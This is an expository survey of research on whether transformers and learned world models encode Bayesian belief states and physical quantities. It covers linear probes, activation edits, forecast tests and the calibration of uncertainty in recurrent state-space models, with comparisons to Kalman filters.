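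However, no single layer contained all these beliefs. The regression worked only when it used the activations of every layer together, which also gave it more freedom to fit. Shai and colleagues reasonably suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that earlier layers keep, because it has to produce only the next-bit forecast. They also note that a hand-built transformer solves this task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. A failed linear probe would therefore not have shown that the beliefs were missing.

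The triangle also depends on the choice of hidden Markov model. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to encode beliefs about the states of a minimal model. They did not test whether the transformer updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### How attention approximates the update

A Bayes filter must apply its corrections one after another, whereas a single attention layer adds up contributions from all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a sum can compute, then looked for that computation in one-layer transformers trained on the same family of three-state processes.

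Their approximation starts from the belief before any letters, $\pi$, and adds a separate correction for each letter. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each other state and $c_s$ is the belief that letter $s$ alone would justify, the approximate belief at position $d$ is

$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} (1 - 3x)^{d-s}\,(c_s - \pi)$$

An older letter counts for less because the state has had more time to change. With $x = 0.15$, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. The trained transformer's attention weights fell with distance at this rate, almost regardless of which letters were in the sequence. Different letters also moved the activations in directions that formed a triangle, as the theory predicted.

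The sum differs from the exact belief because it ignores how the letters combine. If each state emits its own letter 60% of the time and the record is a long run of As, the sum gives a probability of about 0.93 for the first state, but the exact belief levels off at 0.82. The activations after attention formed a fractal that closely matched the one computed from the sum and differed from the belief's fractal. The match weakened when the letters carried much more or much less information about the state.

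After attention, a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. It stretched and compressed the first fractal into nearly the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues give a formula for attention but describe the MLP step only in general terms.

They also predicted that a layer with one set of attention weights (one attention head) would fail when $x$ is greater than 1/3. The factor $1 - 3x$ is then negative, so a letter's correction should change sign with each step back. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. One-head transformers did predict worse on such processes and encoded the belief incompletely. Two-head transformers encoded it completely, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

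This is good evidence about the mechanism, because the theory predicted the attention weights and a failure as well as the final picture. It also shows that a network can encode nearly the right belief without running the filter's recursion. The transformer combined all the letters afresh at each position instead of updating its previous belief.

### What an untrained network contains

Training may contribute little to a good probe score. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols, and varied how clearly the symbols revealed the state. All the transformers came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 as the symbols became less informative.

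But probes on an untrained transformer of the same design did about as well. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the recovered belief and the exact one. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

| Symbols | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
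| Less informative | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Least informative | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probe in the last column used only the last four symbols, with no network, and it beat the trained transformers in every row. In a process like this, recent symbols largely determine the belief, and even a network with random weights passes on information about them.

Shai and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because their regression error fell during training. The hidden states in their task also last longer, so earlier letters matter more. Still, a single $R^2$ from a trained network is hard to interpret without the same figure for an untrained one.

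X's other tests did find some effect of training. One divided the activations into four clusters, treated each as a hidden state and estimated how often the process moved between them. Training brought these estimates closer to the true transition probabilities when the symbols were moderately informative, but made no clear difference when they were most or least informative. Another test replaced an activation with one from a different sequence. With the most informative symbols, a replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction much more than one from the same cluster. With the least informative symbols, this difference was about a hundred times smaller.

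### Replacing one belief with another

Replacing activations tests whether predictions depend on the encoded belief, which a probe can't do. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Beliefs in feedback* on small transformers trained on two interacting agents. Each agent was a simple random machine with its own hidden state, and each took the other's output as its input. The transformers received both agents' outputs and learned to predict the next one.

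If the agents' hidden states are independent at the start, the exact belief about the pair stays a product of two beliefs, one for each agent, because the transformer sees everything that passes between them. Linear probes recovered both beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, and each belief occupied its own part of the activations.

The researchers then replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with the corresponding belief from a different sequence. They compared the new prediction with what Bayes' rule would give for the edited pair of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and that target. Inserting a blend of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as it should if the transformer uses the belief as a continuous quantity.

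This is much better evidence that the transformer uses the belief than a probe score is, though the method did not work for every process tested. The evidence also covers only the next prediction, so it doesn't show how the transformer would update an inserted belief after further observations.

In one test, several agents passed messages around a ring. For five agents, a general joint belief takes $9^5 - 1 = 59{,}048$ numbers to specify, while five separate beliefs take 40. The transformers' activations varied in about as many directions as the separate beliefs did.

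Hiding one agent's outputs removes this advantage, because the two agents' hidden states become correlated in the belief, much as position and velocity are for the cart. In an example with two agents, the exact belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The transformers' activations also became more complex, by widely varying amounts.

### Agents trained on reward

An agent trained to earn reward doesn't have to predict everything it observes. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action. During training, they measured the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the correct belief. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

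In one task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent must remember it until it gets there. With a corridor of length 50, the correct belief carries at most about 6.7 bits, and the best agents' mutual information with it reached an estimated 6.5 bits. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between reward and mutual information was 0.82. The agent's moves always succeed in this version, so the correct belief is always certain, and the test measures memory of the sign and the agent's position more than the handling of uncertainty. When moves sometimes went in a random direction, the correlation was 0.55.

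In another task, an agent climbs a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. The agent's position is continuous, so the researchers approximated the belief with a particle filter. Mutual information again rose with reward during training.

A further experiment added hidden variables that followed random walks and had no effect on reward. The agent also received noisy readings of these variables, which a Kalman filter could have used to track them. As training proceeded, the hidden state shared more information with the belief about the relevant variables and less with the belief about the random walks. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best behaviour in the corridor task. But the hidden state kept some information about the irrelevant variables. When there were four of them, it still shared more information with the belief about them than with the belief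 about the relevant ones, because there was more to know.

Mutual information does not measure how information is encoded. A network that stored its entire history would get the highest possible score, because the belief can be computed from that history. The decline for irrelevant variables is therefore the more informative result, because it shows that the networks discarded part of what they had observed. They discarded more than a predictive state would, partly dropping quantities that affected the observations but not the reward.

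### From a few hidden states to language models

Shai and colleagues' processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word fragments. They point out that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, the full belief would have more dimensions than the network has activations at each position. A network could at best encode it in compressed form. One way to compress it is to keep a separate belief about each part of the world, but Ehrlich and colleagues' results suggest that this works less well when some interactions are hidden, as they usually are in text.

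One way to test larger models is to give them data from small processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six openly available language models of up to about nine billion parameters with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model. The models had no special training, so each had to work out the process from the prompt while keeping track of its hidden state. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best-layer $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99.

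Their controls address several earlier objections. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities do. But probes for these beliefs also scored surprisingly well when the prompt was a random sequence with little or no dependence between letters. As with the untrained transformers, part of the score arises because recent letters are easy to recover. For most processes, the real data gave a higher score than these sequences once the researchers included enough past letters, and that difference is better evidence than the raw $R^2$.

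Balcells and colleagues also inserted different beliefs into the last ten positions. In roughly the last third of the layers, this moved the models' forecasts close to those the inserted belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. However, a belief includes a next-letter forecast, and changing that forecast alone might have produced the effect. It is still unresolved whether the rest of the encoded belief affects later predictions.

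The processes were also favourable cases, because the researchers chose ones with fairly predictable sequences that the models could learn to predict well. Even so, the largest model's forecasts were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. The activations contained more useful information than the forecasts showed.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) kept the hidden process simple but made the data more like real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while an artificial influence on its activations switched among eight settings arranged in a ring. The influence moved only between neighbouring settings, on average after about 20 words or word fragments. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. Because the writing model and the switching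 rule were known, an ideal observer could compute the exact belief about the current setting.

The best layer gave an $R^2$ of only 0.49. The probe identified the current setting 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. Another transformer, trained on text in which the influence could jump to any other setting, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising how each setting affects the text. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to knowledge of the ring, which a filter's predict step would supply. Before the first switch in a document, when that knowledge doesn't help, the two transformers scored the same.

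The lower score doesn't prove that beliefs disappear in realistic text, because the planted influence was weak and the ideal observer knew the writing model exactly, while the new transformer had to learn everything from the text. But even this experiment had one artificial variable with eight known settings. In ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden variables or how they change, so there is no exact belief to compare a language model with.

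## What world models' states contain, and what their forecasts use

A world model trained on camera images can't be judged against an exact belief, because nobody can write down how probable each image is for each possible state. Researchers can still test whether a quantity can be read out of the model's state and whether the model's forecasts depend on it, but the two tests often give different results. Both tests use true values from a simulator or a robot's force sensor.

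### Objects that look identical

Tan and colleagues built their robot-finger simulator, PokeWorld, to run both tests. The finger pushes one object around a flat arena. Each episode draws a new mass, drag and stiffness for the object without changing its appearance. Mass determines how much a given push changes the object's velocity. When the object glides, its speed falls as $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is the drag coefficient, regardless of its mass. Stiffness changes the contact force, which has a higher, shorter peak for a stiff object than for a soft one, but it barely affects the motion afterwards.

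The world models are small JEPAs in which a transformer summarises the record so far, and output layers called heads predict the embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Every model received the camera frames and the force commanded to the finger. Some also received the finger's motion and a touch signal, and some had to predict these signals as well as the embeddings. All the models had the same data, architecture and computing budget.

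If $\theta$ is a hidden property and $x$ the record, no readout can score higher than

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid x)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}$$

which is the score of the exact belief's mean. For the hidden state of a linear-Gaussian system, the Kalman filter's equations supply the variance in the numerator. No such formula exists for PokeWorld, so Tan and colleagues use the score of their separately trained estimator, a recurrent network, as a recovery reference.

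The table gives the readout from 16-step records in which the finger touched the object.

| Inputs besides actions | Predicted besides embeddings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Frames, finger motion, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Frames | Finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Frames | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Frames | Finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
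| Frames, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference, all inputs | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The model in the second row received the full touch signal, from which the reference network could estimate stiffness well, but a probe found no stiffness in its state. Stiffness became readable only in models that had to predict touch. Knowing a property reduces a forecast's squared error only if the property changes the average value of the target. Stiffness hardly changes future frames, but it does change the peak force. As the researchers reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch error, the stiffness readout fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then to 0.10, and to 0.00 at zero weight. This graded decline is good evidence that the models' states contain stiffness because it helps them predict touch.

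Unlike an optimal filter, the recovery reference doesn't set an upper limit on how well a property can be recovered. Given only frames and actions, the reference network scored −0.03 for stiffness, while the world model with the same inputs and a touch target scored 0.43. This is probably because the reference network received the object's path, extracted from the images, while the world model received whole frames, which also show the finger. A world model trained directly on the properties reached a stiffness readout of 0.92, above the best reference on the same inputs. A readout far below the reference still shows that the record contained information the probe couldn't find in the state. But a readout that matches the reference doesn't show that the model has extracted everything, whereas matching a correct Kalman filter would.

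Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on recordings of a real robot with a force sensor in its wrist, using tasks that the models had not trained on. A model that received force but predicted only embeddings had a force readout of −0.16. One that received and predicted force reached 0.88, but the same network scored 0.91 before training, so training had only preserved a force signal that was already there. The readout of force 0.4 seconds ahead is better evidence of learning, since it was 0.38 before training and 0.47 after. A recurrent network trained on the raw record reached 0.46. Unlike in the simulator, predicting force without receiving it did not help, probably because a single low-resolution camera view shows little of the force.

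Reconstructing the image does not guarantee a complete state either. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained a Dreamer-style model on images that mixed four slowly changing hidden quantities with a much more conspicuous distractor. A linear probe could recover the four quantities from the images with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, but from the model's latent variables with only 0.10 when the model had a single number as an extra prediction target. This rose to 0.765 when all four quantities were targets, and each independent target added along the way let the probe recover one more quantity.

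### Forecasting further ahead

Velocity is hard to learn from next-step prediction because it has so little effect on the next step. A PokeWorld step lasts 0.05 seconds. If a model's estimate of a cart's velocity is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, its forecast of the position is wrong by half a centimetre one step ahead and by 8 centimetres 16 steps ahead. The squared error is 256 times larger at 16 steps, so training on the longer forecast penalises the velocity error much more.

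Tan and colleagues tested this with models that received only frames. With one next-step head, the readout was 0.85 for position and 0.30 for velocity. With heads at 1, 4 and 16 steps, it was 0.99 and 0.64. Three next-step heads with the same total weight in training gave 0.91 and 0.39, so most of the gain in velocity came from the longer horizons. With a stronger penalty to keep the embeddings spread out, the next-step model's readout for position fell to 0.05, even though position is visible in every frame. With the longer horizons, it was 0.90.

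LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts only the next frame's embedding, has a similar weakness. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) probed its released versions on four simulated tasks. Position had an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98, but velocity was at or below chance, whether the probe used one embedding or two or three successive ones. This is unavoidable with one embedding, which encodes a single frame, because velocity shows only across successive frames. With several embeddings, even an $R^2$ of 0.95 for position leaves a typical error of 22% of the position's spread, which can easily exceed the movement between frames. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found some velocity in pairs of LeWorldModel embeddings, with a correlation of 0.44 for a robot's gripper, so the result for several frames depends on the details of the test.

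Zhang and colleagues also tested the forecasts directly, using pairs of situations that looked identical but had opposite velocities. In the simulator, the two futures moved more than 230 pixels apart, while the model's forecasts separated by less than 1% as much. The task was pushing a block, and the original simulator stops objects almost immediately, but the researchers turned this damping off for the test. The model had never needed velocity during training, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a similar model could learn to use velocity in a world where objects glide.

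### Drag that the probe barely finds

In records with contact, the drag readout from the PokeWorld model that received and predicted every signal had an $R^2$ of only 0.12. The push dominates these records, and even the reference network reached only 0.41. In records of free glides, the reference network recovered drag almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The world model's readout was also much better there, but still well below the reference network's.

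Its forecasts nevertheless depended on drag almost exactly as they should. An object that starts at a speed of 1 unit per second glides 0.66 units in 16 steps with the lowest drag in PokeWorld and 0.24 with the highest. With the starting state and the other properties held fixed, the slope ratio for the predicted distance was 1.04, where 1 would match the physics. (The forecasts were somewhat too short overall, which this ratio doesn't penalise.)

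A model can make such forecasts without storing drag as a separate number. Suppose its state contains the object's speed $v$ and the distance $D$ that it will glide in the next $T$ seconds. Then

$$\frac{D}{v} = \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma T}}{\gamma}$$

so the two numbers determine drag exactly. But a linear probe can only add multiples of $v$ and $D$, and can't divide one by the other. It would recover drag imperfectly, even though the forecast was perfect. This is only one possible explanation, and small neural-network probes also failed to find much drag in the contact records.

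A probe's result also depends on how much data it was trained on. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a linear probe of LeWorldModel's state recovered physical quantities with an $R^2$ of 0.27 when trained on 1% of the available examples and 0.73 when trained on 25%, with the same world model in both cases. A failed probe therefore shows only that one kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, couldn't extract the quantity. Finding out whether the model lacks that quantity in any usable form requires testing its forecasts.

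### Readable quantities that the forecasts misuse

Tan and colleagues then tried to make the hidden properties easier to read by adding training targets in which each property appears in a simple way. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps of a glide, which equals $-0.2\gamma$. A probe could then read drag on glides almost perfectly, but the model's predicted glides became *longer* as drag increased. The head that predicted the new target used the drag information correctly, while the head that forecast the object's position did not, and training had never required the two to agree.

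Further tests used scenes where each property should matter: a push on a resting object for mass, an impact for stiffness, and the release of a moving object for drag. For mass and stiffness, the researchers ran two action sequences from the same starting point and compared the predicted difference in outcome with the real difference. All three models in the table also received the object's position and velocity.

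| Measurement | Baseline | Extra targets | Given the true properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness: readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio for the effect on peak force | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag: readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

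The extra targets greatly improved the readout of mass and drag, but they improved the forecasts' use of these properties much less. Results were better for stiffness, presumably because the models had to predict the peak force itself. Even a model that was given the true mass adjusted its forecasts for it only about half as much as it should have.

To locate the problem, Tan and colleagues froze the model trained with extra targets and trained new heads on its state. They measured error in the predicted effect of a push on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no effect. A head trained to predict future embeddings scored 0.34, and giving it the true properties lowered its error only to 0.33. A head trained on the effect of the push scored 0.19 without being given those properties. They conclude that the head's training objective limited the forecasts more than the contents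 of the state did.

That holds for the average error but not for the use of mass. On the baseline model, a head trained on the effect of the push also scored 0.19, but its predictions hardly varied with mass (slope ratio 0.06). On the model with extra targets, the ratio was 0.60. The predictions used mass only when the state contained it and the head was trained on a task where mass mattered.

### Changing the state directly

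Researchers have edited the states of world models, as they did with beliefs in transformers. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) tried this on IRIS, a transformer that predicts Atari frames as sequences of symbols. The study also probed DIAMOND, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise.

In the game Breakout, linear probes of IRIS and DIAMOND recovered the paddle's position and the score with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Probes of the raw pixels did just as well, so these results are no evidence that the models had learned anything. The evidence is better for the ball's horizontal position, which probes recovered with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, compared with −1.31 for raw pixels and −1.21 for an untrained network. But scores that far below zero suggest that the control probes overfitted, which makes the contrast less impressive. *Does Physics Live in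 the Activations?* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison for video-generating models, where probes recovered gravity accurately from the activations but not from the input, even with all the noise removed.

Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found and used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted symbols changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of 0.97 each for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. At a shift of 40 units, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these representations.

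The correlation can't support that conclusion. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in almost any direction that affects the output. Evenly spaced numbers starting from zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so an arbitrary direction could easily give the same result. Zhang reports controls for the probes but no shifts along random directions. The KL divergence also doesn't show how the prediction changed, such as whether the ball appeared further to the right when the edit should have moved it there.

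Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, used a more careful edit on a network that predicts a pendulum's next position and velocity. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then replaced the activation's component along the probe's direction with its value from a moment when the pendulum had a different energy. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than one along a random direction. This prediction doesn't require the energy, because the current position and velocity already determine the next ones. They also trained a new head on the same frozen activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on the energy, and the correlation was 0.97.

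A model may still use a quantity even if editing it has no effect. Liao and Cao point out that if the network stores several copies, replacing one leaves the others in place. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found a related problem in large video encoders, including the JEPA-based V-JEPA 2. A ball's direction of motion became readable about a third of the way through the network, but it was spread across so many dimensions that the researchers had to edit dozens of them together to control it.

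An edit can also change a probe's output without changing the model's forecasts. *Reading the Room* (2026) studied a direction in a Dreamer-style model that indicated when its predictions were unreliable. Removing this direction changed the probe's score by −0.586, compared with an average of about 0.001 for 50 random directions. But on two measures of the model's forward dynamics, removing it had no more effect than removing a random direction, so the direction indicated unreliable forecasts without causing them.

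Most of these tests cover only one step, but a planner relies on longer rollouts. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore requires a single edit to start the intended trajectory, and compares it with no edit, a random edit and an edit meant for a different target. *Compact but Moving* (2026) describes a successful test by Liu and Chen in a simulated world with two objects. They edited a recurrent model's state once to specify a different velocity, and the next 12 predicted steps followed the new course. The edit needed at least four dimensions to work. This is stronger evidence that the forecasts use velocity than any probe score, although the simulated world was very simple.

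### Training the state on physical quantities

If a model's state lacks a quantity, its designers can train the state to predict it. Yan and colleagues did this with LeWorldModel for a simulated robot arm. At first, a probe could barely recover the rotation of the robot's hand about the vertical axis, and its output had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true rotation. Adding a training target for the robot's actions did not help. The correlation rose to 0.98 after Yan and colleagues trained the model to predict the robot's recorded state from each embedding, and the change in its joint angles from each pair of embeddings.

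This result also serves as a recovery reference. The frames must have shown the rotation clearly all along, so the camera didn't cause the original model's failure. The result is weaker evidence of what the new model has learned, because the researchers trained it to output the same quantity they then measured.

The new model's states were also more useful for planning. A small network trained on them for five passes through the data reached its goal in 95.0% of attempts, compared with 80.7% for the original model. Making the robot's state easier to read was not the main reason for this improvement. Training with only the state target gave an average correlation of 0.93 for the robot's state and 81.3% planning success, while training with only the target for changes in joint angles gave a correlation of 0.69 and 93.3% success. The planner also chose its actions without using the world model's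 forecasts, so its success isn't evidence that the forecasts use the rotation.

*JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer separation on simulated tabletop tasks. Training the state to predict the objects' positions raised the position readout from 0.978 to 0.991, but raised the success rate only from 53.6% to 53.7%. The paper's own method trains a second encoder on the simulator's true states, and requires forecasts made from images to match the future embeddings of both the images and the true states. With this method, the position readout stayed at 0.978, while success rose to 78.2%. Rollout error also fell by about 70%, even when the researchers discarded the original predictor and trained a new one on the frozen states, so the states themselves had become easier to forecast.

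Targets like these require accurate measurements. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) instead uses rough ranges, such as a satellite-navigation receiver might provide. For a cart on a two-metre rail, the weakest supervision in the paper would give a range 20 centimetres wide, centred up to 10 centimetres from the true position. An encoder learns to match these ranges. The designer supplies the equations of motion, and training estimates their unknown constants, such as the mass of a pole. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the learned constants came close to the true ones.

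The forecasts in this design have to use the physical variables because the equations take them as inputs. The design resembles a Kalman filter in that the designer decides what the numbers mean, but its sensor is a neural network that interprets images. It is just as vulnerable to a miscalibrated sensor. Mao and colleagues generated their ranges by adding random errors that average zero, so with enough data the encoder can learn the true position. If a real receiver always placed the cart 10 centimetres too far along the rail, the encoder would learn that offset too, and the forecasts would not show it.

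## Whether a world model's uncertainty tracks its errors

An agent that plans with a world model's forecasts also needs an estimate of when they are likely to be wrong. A Kalman filter computes its uncertainty at every step, and that uncertainty is correct if the filter's model of the system is correct. Recurrent state-space models, the family that includes the Dreamer systems, also output variances, but these may not be reliable in the same way.

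### Inside a recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the design for an agent that plans from camera images. Its latent state has two parts. The memory $h_t$ is a list of 200 numbers that a recurrent network updates without adding any randomness of its own. The stochastic state $z_t$ is a list of 30 numbers that the model draws from bell curves. With $a_t$ for the action and $y_t$ for the image, one step is

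$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{prior: } p(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad \text{posterior: } q(z_t \mid h_t, y_t)$$

The prior corresponds to a filter's predict step, and the posterior to its correct step. For each, a network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 30 numbers. The model draws $z_t$ from the posterior while images arrive, and from the prior during a rollout. A decoder, $p(y_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, reconstructs the image from both parts of the state.

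Training maximises

$$\sum_t \Big( E\big[\log p(y_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, y_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)\big] \Big)$$

The first term rewards states from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The second penalises differences between posterior and prior, which trains the prior to predict what the image will add. The sum is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the images. It equals that log-probability only if the encoder produces the exact distribution of the latent states given the entire record.

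Without the memory part of its state, the model had trouble retaining information over many steps, and without the stochastic part, the agent didn't learn at all. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the randomness may give the planner a safety margin.

### How far the Kalman comparison goes

They also remark that the design can be thought of as a nonlinear Kalman filter. Each part of the design corresponds loosely to a part of the filter.

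| Kalman filter | Recurrent state-space model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance from the last step | Memory and one sample of $z_{t-1}$ | Neither comes with a variance |
| Predicted mean and covariance | Prior | A network outputs the variance instead of computing it from the earlier uncertainty |
| Gain times innovation | Posterior | Nothing forces the network to apply Bayes' rule |
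| Observation matrix $H$ and noise $R$ | Decoder | It shapes training but plays no part in the correction |
| Covariances between hidden variables | Thirty separate variances | The bell curves leave out correlations |

The lack of a covariance over the memory $h_t$ is probably the most serious gap. If the network works out the cart's velocity from earlier frames, it keeps it in $h_t$ as a plain number with no explicit variance. The network might store its uncertainty as another number in the memory, but finding it would take a probe.

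The variance of the prior is also easy to misread because it leaves out uncertainty about the current state. In the earlier random walk with process variance 1, the settled Kalman filter has a belief with variance 1, so its prediction of the next state has variance 2. A recurrent state-space model with the same belief and the correct process variance would draw one sample from the belief and output a prior with variance 1, which covers only the randomness of the next step. The rest appears only if one runs the model many times on the same readings and pools the results.

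### State, world and model

A prediction can involve three kinds of uncertainty. A belief describes uncertainty about the state, such as the unknown velocity of a cart whose sensor measures only position. Even if the state were known exactly, randomness in the world, such as the next push on the cart, would still make the future uncertain. Uncertainty about the model is uncertainty about the rules, such as whether the rail slopes.

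A standard Kalman filter represents the first with its covariance $P_k$ and the second with $Q$ and $R$. It does not represent the third, because it takes $F$ and $H$ as known. A designer who suspects a slope can add it to the state as another unknown, like the sensor offset earlier, but this only works for model errors the designer has thought of.

Machine-learning papers usually call randomness "aleatoric" and ignorance about the model "epistemic". Uncertainty about the state doesn't fit this division well. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count partial observability as aleatoric, although further observations can reduce it. The distinction matters in practice because, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to gather information, whereas aleatoric uncertainty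 may call for cautious control however much data the agent has.

A single recurrent state-space model has no explicit measure of epistemic uncertainty. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of predictors on the same task, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so the disagreement serves as the measure.

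### Why the 2018 design overestimates randomness

Becker and Neumann found a flaw in how these models learn. The encoder estimates each latent state from the previous one and the current image, and never revises an earlier estimate. They illustrate this with a stranger who tells you that a box contains a hamster. You believe it, but when the box opens, a cat jumps out. You would normally conclude that the stranger lied, but if you couldn't revise your earlier belief, you would have to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

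A model trained this way represents its own earlier mistakes as randomness in the world. The training bound also can't be tight in general, even for a linear-Gaussian system, because the exact distribution of a past state depends on later observations that the encoder does not use.

The random walk illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose training can change only the process variance and the encoder, which is linear-Gaussian and takes the previous sample and the new reading as input. The bound is then highest at a process variance of about 2.4, although the true value is 1. The current estimate is still almost as accurate as the Kalman filter's, with a mean squared error of 1.02 against 1, and the pooled samples have a variance of 1.04. But after a ten-step rollout the predicted variance is about 25 while the expected squared error is 11, so the 95% interval is about 50% too wide.

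Becker and Neumann ran a similar test on a linear system with four hidden variables, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 50 steps. A model trained with the standard bound greatly overestimated the process variance. A model trained with a bound that used later observations, as a smoother does, recovered the true variance and learned a transition matrix about ten times closer to the real one. The test left out the deterministic memory, so it doesn't measure the error in a complete Dreamer-style model.

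The agents do well even though the scheme is wrong. Becker and Neumann argue that this is because the inflated randomness keeps the model from being overconfident in situations it has rarely seen, and so unintentionally substitutes for an explicit measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their experiments are consistent with this argument but do not settle it. When they added smoothing to the standard model, the agents earned less reward. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to imitate uncertainty about its weights, did not recover the lost reward.

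Their replacement, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, was a forerunner of KalMamba. Like KalMamba, it applies a Kalman filter to the output of an image encoder and uses a smoother for training. It has no separate deterministic memory, and it uses dropout in the transition network to represent epistemic uncertainty.

On standard control tasks, which are nearly deterministic, the new model matched the old one only with dropout. It did better when moving discs or walls hid parts of the image, when images arrived only every four to eight steps, and when it had to combine occasional images with frequent readings from the robot's own body. Adding noise to the actions increased its advantage in the last two settings. These are the conditions in which a filter should help. But the image experiments measured reward and did not check the model's variances against its errors, so only the linear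 test shows directly that the new training bound estimates randomness correctly.

### Falling disagreement, growing error

Overestimating variance at least makes a model too cautious. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more dangerous failure in the measure of epistemic uncertainty. They trained Dreamer-style agents on four simulated control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), with five random seeds per task. They then trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state.

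They took the ten starting states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest for each trained model, and ran 50-step rollouts in which the agent chose the actions. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator to find the true outcome, and measured the error as the average absolute difference between predicted and actual body positions.

The position error kept growing from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. When the model received a new observation at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

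Berger and colleagues' explanation is that rollouts drift towards regions of the latent space that are well covered by the training data. Suppose a rollout has the cart at two metres when the real cart is at five. All five networks may agree on the cart's next position, because the training data contained many carts at two metres. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step from the imagined state, but not whether that state is correct. Unlike a Kalman filter's predict step, it doesn't carry earlier uncertainty forward.

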